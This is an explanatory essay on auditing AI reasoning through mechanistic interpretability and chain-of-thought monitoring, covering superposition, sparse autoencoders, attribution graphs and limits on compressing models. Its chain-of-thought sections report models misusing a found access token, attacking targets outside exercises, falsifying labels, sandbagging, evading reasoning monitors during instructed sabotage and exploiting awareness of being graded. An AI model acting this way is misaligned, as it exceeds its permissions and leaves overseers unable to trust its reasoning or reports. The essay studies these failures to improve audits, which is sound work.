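# Auditing AI reasoning by reading model internals, and whether those internals fit human concepts

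## What an audit of AI reasoning needs, and what can be read inside a model

In an audit of AI reasoning, auditors try to establish why an AI system made a decision and whether its reasons were acceptable. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read this text, called the chain of thought. They can also record activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain these numbers, disagree about how much of a model's internal activity people can describe in human concepts, and how useful activations are to auditors depends on the answer.

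One example is a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and changes software on someone's behalf. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of its coding agent, Codex, and had the new model redo the final turn of each one in a simulated workspace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that an automated monitor flagged 34 of the runs (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one of those runs, the user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model went through a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted it to take the token.

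At a million tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 630 serious flags. The monitor also raised milder flags on 13.62% of the tasks, which would add about 136,000 flags a day, more than any team of people could investigate by hand.

An auditor who looks into the token case wants to know why the model took the token. The model may have processed it as one more debugging tool, or it may have internally represented the access as off limits and gone ahead anyway. If the model wrote down a reason, the auditor needs to know whether that reason caused the action. The auditor also worries that training may have given the model an unintended aim, which will affect its behavior in other tasks.

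### Three audit tasks

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. They distinguish auditability from explainability. An auditor can check a system's logs, documentation and training data even if nobody can explain its decisions. The EU AI Act requires evidence of this kind, in the form of technical documentation and performance logs, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Explainability is one of the Act's underlying principles, but Verma and colleagues point out that the Act specifies no technique for achieving it in an audit.

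Auditing the reasoning itself can mean three rather different jobs, and a method that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The most familiar purpose of an audit is to explain one decision. For example, when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant or a regulator may ask why. The auditor needs to find what caused this particular refusal, and can test a proposed cause by changing it and checking whether the decision changes. The model's behavior on other applications matters only if it helps explain this one.

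Auditors searching for an unknown flaw need only one confirmed example to succeed. A tool can therefore miss a great deal and still be useful, provided that the auditors can check its leads by other means. Such an audit need not explain any single decision. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The investigation revealed a systematic bias against defendants of colour.

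Certifying that a class of flaw is absent is much harder, because the auditor must make a claim about everything the model might do. Behavioural tests support such claims only weakly. In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult hacking exercises with a tempting shortcut planted outside the permitted target. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In another test described in the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it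 out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much that influenced its actions.

Tests of a model's behaviour can easily miss rare flaws. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, an auditor who tried only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. These limits of testing are the main reason people hope to certify models by examining their internals, where a flaw might be visible even while it is dormant.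 To do so, an auditor must account for every part of the model that could produce the flaw, including parts that no one has managed to explain.

Getting access to the model is also difficult. Audits by a company's own staff have little credibility with outsiders, and Verma and colleagues add that the results seldom leave the company. Independent auditors are more credible, but they can examine only what the developer lets them see. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Reading activations requires deeper access, because the auditor has to run the model and record what happens inside it.

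### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It first splits the input into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Each token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every later stage of the model reads from and adds to.

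The stages are called layers, and a large model has dozens of them, one after another. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. If x is the residual stream at one position, a layer does the following, leaving aside some rescaling:

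x → x + attention(x, earlier positions)
x → x + MLP(x)

The MLP consists of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the entries of x by its own fixed weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that turns most negative values into roughly zero. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation a. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector v to the residual stream. The weights therefore determine which pattern in x the neuron responds to, and v is the pattern it writes.

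After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. Tokens with higher scores are more probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next.

Because the layers only add to the stream, a researcher can work out how much one neuron contributed directly to a choice. Suppose a loan model is about to write either "approve" or "refuse", a neuron's activation is 3, and each unit of activation raises the score of "refuse" by 0.5 relative to "approve". The neuron then shifts the scores by 1.5 in favor of "refuse", which multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Its indirect effects are harder to trace because later layers also use its output.

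The weights are the model's parameters. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each input. Engineers don't choose the weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training starts with random values and adjusts them over trillions of predictions, each time making the right next word slightly more likely. Researchers can inspect every parameter and activation of the finished model, which is far more complete access than neuroscientists have to a brain, but they may still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

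Researchers can do three things with an activation. The simplest is to read it. They run the model on many texts, record the activation's value each time, and look for what the texts with high values have in common. Single neurons are often poor units for this, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns across many activations that seem to stand for one concept. Their tools include probes, which are small classifiers that each detect one property; sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary; and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a list of words it makes the model more likely to say. Reading alone shows only correlations. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a loan application mentions debt may have no influence on the decision.

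Ablation tests whether a part of the model influences its decision. The researcher switches the part off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and runs the model again. If the refusal turns into an approval, the part mattered. An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the part had no influence, because some models contain several groups of components that do the same job. Researchers have also seen other components take over the function of a disabled part, which Quanta Magazine calls "emergent self-repair".

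Researchers can also edit an activation by replacing it with another value, often one copied from a different run. Suppose a model approves one loan application and refuses another that differs only in the applicant's postcode. The researcher copies the activations of a few components from the approved run into the refused one. If the model then approves the application, those components carried the information that made the difference, and the auditor has evidence that the postcode mattered and some idea of where in the model it had its effect. These results can mislead too, because even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's answers about it by editing somewhere else.

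### What "legible" means

Knowing where something happens is of little use to an auditor who cannot say what it is. A part of a model is legible if someone can describe it briefly enough for a person to grasp, and accurately enough to predict what the part does. These two requirements pull against each other, and it helps to put the trade-off in symbols. Let a(x) be the activation of some part on input x, and let D be a description of that part in words. A reader who has only D, and the input, guesses the activation; call the guess g(x, D). The description then has a length, and it has an error:

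error(D) = the average, over many inputs, of (a(x) − g(x, D))²

D can range from a full list of the weights that feed into the part to a single word such as "money". The full list has zero error, but nobody can hold it in mind. Anyone can grasp the single word, but the part may be inactive on half the texts about money and active on some unrelated ones. Each added clause ("also the word 'interest' in contracts, but not prices in recipes") makes D somewhat more accurate but longer. A part is legible if a sentence or two removes most of the error, but not if that takes pages of exceptions, however orderly the computation may be mathematically. The same test works for a part's effects, using the change in the model's output instead of the activation.

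Legibility in this sense depends on who is reading and on which inputs are averaged. A specialist may need fewer words than a layperson. A description may also be accurate on ordinary text but wrong in rare cases. Such a description might be enough to explain an ordinary loan refusal, but it could not certify that a model has no hidden flaw, because a hidden flaw is likely to show up in rare cases.

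Fazl Barez, Tony Wu and collaborators, whose survey of the field the University of Oxford announced in November 2026, propose judging an explanation by how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it covers that behaviour, whether its findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people understand it. An explanation that is easy to understand can still do badly on all the other criteria.

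### Why the written reasoning is not enough

The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for an explanation that people understand, because it is usually in plain language. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next. One pass through the layers allows only a fixed amount of computation, so the model has to use the text as working memory on long problems. But some influences on the answer can bypass the text. On short problems, the model can compute the whole answer in its layers before it writes anything.

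OpenAI measures how much the text reveals with a suite of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the experimenters plant a hint in the prompt, and the monitor must determine whether it changed the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took to solve a math problem, or determine whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

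On these tests, OpenAI found that monitors given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given everything, including the model's actions, also generally did worse. Only monitors given the actions alone did better, and part of that gain was accidental. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

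Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none at all. Where its reasoning is longer, the gap with Sol mostly closes. Two sets of tests are exceptions, and these should concern an auditor most. In one set, health questions included a patient's opinion as the planted influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers in this set acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so in this respect they were a better guide than its chain of thought.

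Astra can also control its written reasoning when asked. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that the reasoning models of the time struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. By September this was no longer true. In a test that combines ordinary exam questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. One question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and Astra was told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly, so the written reasoning didn't show how it reached the answer.

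Such abilities matter if a model uses them to avoid detection. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage alongside a genuine coding task, it was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that saw only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught almost all successful sabotage. Astra could also underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors built to detect that behaviour. These experiments tested what Astra can do under instruction, so they provide little evidence about what it is inclined to do. In a separate evaluation, however, learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead Astra to shorten that reasoning disproportionately.

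Models can also do more than before without writing out their reasoning. One measure of this is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. UK AISI's results suggest that Astra's horizon without any chain of thought may be about ten times that of earlier models. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its working on a hard problem inside text about something else, so misconduct that takes long reasoning should still leave a written trace. As the horizon without a chain of thought lengthens, fewer kinds of misconduct will require written reasoning.

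Astra drew 34 serious flags on the coding tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, and OpenAI takes the drop as evidence of better alignment. It probably is, since Astra also did better on tests that looked only at actions. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so a model that wrote down less evidence of misconduct would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the results reinforce the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

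Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that in coding exercises with a high risk of cheating, about 24% of training episodes contained signs that the model was aware of being graded. The model almost never wrote this down, and only tools that read its internals could detect the signs. In about 6% of the episodes, the model actively exploited that awareness. An auditor with only the transcripts would have missed nearly all of this, and could not have used them to check whether the tools had read the model correctly.

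## The case that models can be fully reverse-engineered

The most ambitious way to check a model without relying on what it writes is to reverse-engineer it completely. Some researchers, many of them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect that a trained network can be divided into parts that people can name, and that these parts and their connections account for what the network does. An auditor could then work out why a model made a decision, as an engineer works out what a device does from its wiring diagram.

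### The circuits programme

This research programme began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described what they had learned from thousands of hours of studying single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features, which correspond to directions in a network's activations, are its basic units; that weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

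Their most carefully studied example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images generated to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated them, that neuron responded less and the next one in the family responded more. The weights also fit this explanation, since each neuron adds up signals from simpler curve detectors positioned along the curve. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a substitute by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. This last test is the most convincing, because a person who can rebuild a part from its description has probably understood it.

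Other neurons combine simpler parts into objects. One car detector responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Some neurons puzzled the researchers at first, including a group that responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This group turned out to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Nobody had expected such a feature, but it can be described briefly.

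### What a complete account would allow

Chris Olah, who led this work, later co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long term, he hoped developers could scan a finished model for problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users trick it into breaking its rules. They would then correct the model through training and scan it again, as a doctor might use a brain MRI before and after treatment. Amodei would "bet strongly" that such scans will become reliable within five to ten years, though he worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

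The scan would have to stay independent of training. If a developer trains a model until its scans look clean, the model may learn to produce clean scans while keeping its flaws. Amodei therefore recommends treating interpretability as a hidden test that developers use sparingly and don't train on.

A complete account would help with all three audit tasks. An auditor could trace a single loan refusal to the words in the application that caused it. Amodei points out that the law already keeps opaque models out of some mortgage assessments, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Auditors looking for unknown flaws could go through a list of the model's features and investigate the suspicious ones.

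Full reverse-engineering would make the biggest difference to certification. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed identifying every feature in a model, so that auditors could make claims about all of them. An auditor would want to show that no "deception" feature takes part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. Checking whether such a feature exists would not be enough, because any model that can follow a crime novel has to represent deception. Likewise, a lender's auditor would want to show that no path leads from features for an applicant's ethnicity to a refusal.

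Such a claim would cover even untested inputs, but only if the list is complete. It also assumes that features account for everything the model computes. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that weaker claims about features are probably true but that the strong version, which this plan needs, probably isn't. The brain scan is a more modest goal, since it only has to find most problems with high probability.

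### Why single neurons mislead: superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes a model's features harder to list than if each neuron stood for one concept. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

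The car detector suggests an explanation. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of reserving a neuron for cars. This lets the network use fewer neurons, and later layers can usually distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely appear in the same place. The researchers called this superposition.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose part of a model has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, in which to record three features: whether a text is about debt, chess or volcanoes. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

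debt = (1, 0)
chess = (−0.5, 0.87)
volcanoes = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model records a feature by adding its direction to h = (h₁, h₂). It reads a feature back by multiplying h by that feature's direction entry by entry, adding the two products, and replacing any negative result with zero. A text about debt alone gives h = (1, 0). The results are 1 for debt and −0.5 for each of the others, which become zero, so the model recovers the features perfectly. A text about both debt and chess gives h = (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the model recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three topics appear together, their directions cancel out to h = (0, 0), and the model can't recover any of them.

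These errors do little harm if the features are rare. If each topic independently appears in 1% of texts, about 98% of the texts about debt mention neither chess nor volcanoes, and the model processes them without error.

A researcher who studied h₁ by itself would find a number that rises for debt and falls for both chess and volcanoes, and would struggle to say what it means. All three concepts are still there, each along its own direction. So the optimists don't regard polysemantic neurons as evidence against nameable parts, because the parts may exist but be hard to identify from individual neurons.

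Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. When features were common, the networks stored as many as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more, arranging them in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Networks that couldn't remove negative readings never stored more features than they had dimensions. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. A large model would have far more room for superposition, though, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that barely overlap.

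### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

To recover the features, researchers have to find their directions without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on activations recorded from the model. Let x be one such list of activations. The autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into f, a list of feature activations that is usually much longer than x. Each row of W_enc holds the pattern one feature responds to, and b_enc shifts the threshold for that feature to become active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each activation is either zero or positive. The second line, the decoder, produces x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the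 feature activations. The constant b_dec supplies whatever is common to all inputs.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large number of recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction, which penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total feature activation, and λ sets its weight. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 or include that length in the penalty. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

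The sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the model's own features. In the example above, a text about chess gives x = (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the chess direction can rebuild x with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. One that has learned only "left", (−1, 0), and "up", (0, 1), can rebuild x just as well, but it needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Over many texts, training therefore favours the three original directions, even though the autoencoder is given no labels for debt, chess or volcanoes.

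The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strength. For a single active feature of true strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the estimate f is 0.95. A higher λ gives fewer active features and shorter explanations, but poorer reconstructions.

Researchers label each feature the autoencoder finds by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or they have another language model do this. Amodei gives "genres of music that express discontent" as an example of how specific the labels can be. Researchers can also turn a feature up and watch the effect. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

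Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those features covered about 3% at best. Sparse autoencoders also leave some activations unexplained, so even a much larger set of features could have gaps.

### From features to circuits

A list of features shows what a model represents, but an auditor also needs to know how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for following these steps. They first build a replacement model, a copy in which more readable components stand in for the MLP layers. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict what each MLP will write to the residual stream. Each of its features reads from the stream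 at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)
ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + W_dec²→ˡ a² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also zeroes small positive values. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises prediction errors and feature activity.

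The replacement model is an imperfect copy. The largest one built for a small 18-layer model matched the original's next token on 50% of prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections, called error nodes, for everything the features miss, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

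Next, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. If a feature with activation a connects to a later feature through weight w, the arrow between them has strength a × w. For example, a feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the later feature's input. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, which shows how much each source contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they keep only the nodes and arrows that most affect the output. The smaller graph typically has about 90% fewer nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group the remaining features with similar meanings by hand.

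The graph remains a hypothesis, because the replacement model might reach the same answer in a different way from the original. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the effect of switching off the earlier feature, which makes the graphs a good but far from perfect guide to what matters. In a broader comparison of edits to the two models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

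### A worked case: the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first.

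In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that prompt the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together raised the score of "Austin". The graph also showed a connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before intervening on the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model then gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%. Substituting features for Georgia produced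 "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although the researchers had to amplify the Byzantine features four times as much as those for the American states. These results are strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state influenced the answer.

Such clear results were not typical. Lindsey and colleagues published examples that had worked, but they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

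One reason for the failures is that the method takes attention as given. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the letter B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Error nodes can also hide the explanation. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. An audit for misuse would have to deal with many prompts of this kind.

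To certify a model, an auditor would also have to rule out a connection on every input, not just on single prompts, which requires examining the weights between features directly. Superposition makes this difficult. In the example with two numbers, the debt and chess directions overlap, so anything that reads one also picks up some of the other. The weights therefore seem to connect unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these spurious connections a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and had turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid them. Attribution graphs are the most successful version of the method, but they explain one output at a time, which suits the auditor of a loan refusal much better than someone trying to certify a model.

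### Why a model's parts might resemble human concepts

Separating a model into parts is of limited use if people can't understand the parts. Optimists think people will understand them, because Olah and colleagues saw similar curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, and neuroscientists believe that brains contain them too. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares this to the similar anatomies of different animals. The researchers acknowledged that their 2020 evidence was anecdotal, and it came mostly from simple visual features.

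John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered a more general argument in 2021, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a system make no difference to anything far from it. For example, the position of each molecule in a gas hardly matters to an engine, but summaries such as temperature and pressure do. Wentworth expects very different minds to settle on roughly the same summaries, because the world determines which ones are useful. If so, a capable model would have concepts such as "tree" or "debt" for the same reasons people do.

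Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They tested this on pictures with matching captions by checking whether an image model and a language model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

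Some evidence from 2025 supports convergence. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues converted the vectors that one model assigns to texts into those of another model without showing their translator any matching pairs, so the two sets of vectors must have had a similar structure. Lindsey and colleagues found features inside Haiku that work across languages. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did.

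Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks have not learned anything more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. This weaker form of agreement may be enough for many everyday concepts.

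Convergence between models also isn't enough for an auditor. Models could converge on concepts that people lack, and models trained on human writing may share human concepts mainly because of that training. Even when the concepts are familiar, a model may combine them in unfamiliar ways. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the total is near 92, and the other calculates from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

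## The case that model internals have no short human description

Haiku's method of addition is unusual, but anyone can follow it once it is explained. Sceptics doubt that much of a model's computation is this easy to follow. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it is only an assumption that AI reasons through processes a person could grasp. They would put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will fail.

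People often confuse three reasons for doubting that model internals have a short human description. First, a model may be incompressible, meaning that much of it is a mass of facts and special cases with no shorter summary. Second, each part may be easy to describe, but there may be too many parts for anyone to survey. Third, the model may use concepts that people don't have. The distinction matters because a tireless reader would help with a description that is merely long, but not with a concept that nobody can put into words.

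### Facts and special cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott first point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with roughly a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. The model is therefore about a billion times larger than the explanation people want. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in photographs, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

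They also compare models with people. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why, because the choice came from many small influences that the driver never noticed. A model's decision could also come from many small influences, in which case there would be no single reason for an auditor to find.

In some experiments that fit this picture, a short description worked until researchers tried it on new cases. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model. On another dataset, the neuron responded most to quite different sentences that lacked the pattern. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When the team slightly changed the format of the task, those components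 explained the model's behavior less well.

Unrelated facts can't be summarized briefly because they share no pattern that would shorten the description. Suppose a model stores a million such facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers. Recording one answer takes about 10 bits, so recording them all takes about 10 million. A one-kilobyte paragraph has 8,000 bits, enough for about 800 of the answers, or 0.08%, however it is worded.

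Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the argument general. Let f be the model and g an explanation, which Rao treats as a simpler function that imitates the model. K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Then:

if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer than that.

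Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the model's predictions. They prove that, for a completely faithful explanation:

expected log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ expected complexity of the right output − small terms

A completely faithful explanation of a model has to be long if the task is complex and the model is good at it. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can compute all the model's predictions, and then needs some extra bits to write down the right output. The number of extra bits is roughly the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the right outputs. The explanation and the extra bits together amount to a program for the right output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest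 such program. When the model is good, there are few extra bits, so the explanation has to make up most of that length.

These results rule out less than they may seem to. Rao's theorem requires only one mismatch, which may be on an input that nobody cares about. A single loan decision is just "approve" or "refuse", so the right-hand side of Suzuki and Wang's inequality is at most a few bits, and even a very short explanation satisfies it. The inequality becomes restrictive for long outputs, or for thousands of decisions treated as one output.

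Both results also measure description length for a reader who starts with almost no background knowledge. In Rao's framework, switching the reference computer changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as an encyclopaedia. An auditor who has an encyclopaedia can describe many of the model's facts briefly, by saying that it answers questions about capital cities correctly and listing the mistakes.

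The facts may be readable too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons in language models to see what made them get facts wrong. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, which confirms that models don't store each fact in a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

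The best reply for auditors is that they seldom need to explain the whole model. Rao shows that a local explanation, which has to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs, can be much simpler than a global one. A lending model may contain thousands of special rules, of which only two or three affect a given applicant. Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Local explanations can still be hard to find, as the many unsuccessful attribution graphs for Haiku show.

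Incomplete explanations are a bigger problem for certification, where an auditor wants to guarantee that a flaw is absent. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that compressing a model to its main patterns loses the edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Suppose an explanation predicts a model's decisions correctly on all but one input in 10,000. Its average error is tiny, but at a million decisions a day it would be wrong about 100 times, probably in unusual situations. Rao likewise distinguishes average from worst-case error, because a low average puts no useful limit on the worst case. Rao also concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error all at once. Guaranteeing that a flaw is absent requires something close to this combination, unless the guarantee covers a narrow enough property.

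### More description than anyone can read

Now suppose that the pessimists about compression are wrong, and that every neuron has an accurate one-line description. The list would still be enormous. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons in each. At 15 words per neuron:

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons
1,638,400 × 15 ≈ 24.6 million words

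A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,640 hours, or 41 40-hour weeks, to read the text, and would have forgotten most of it by the end.

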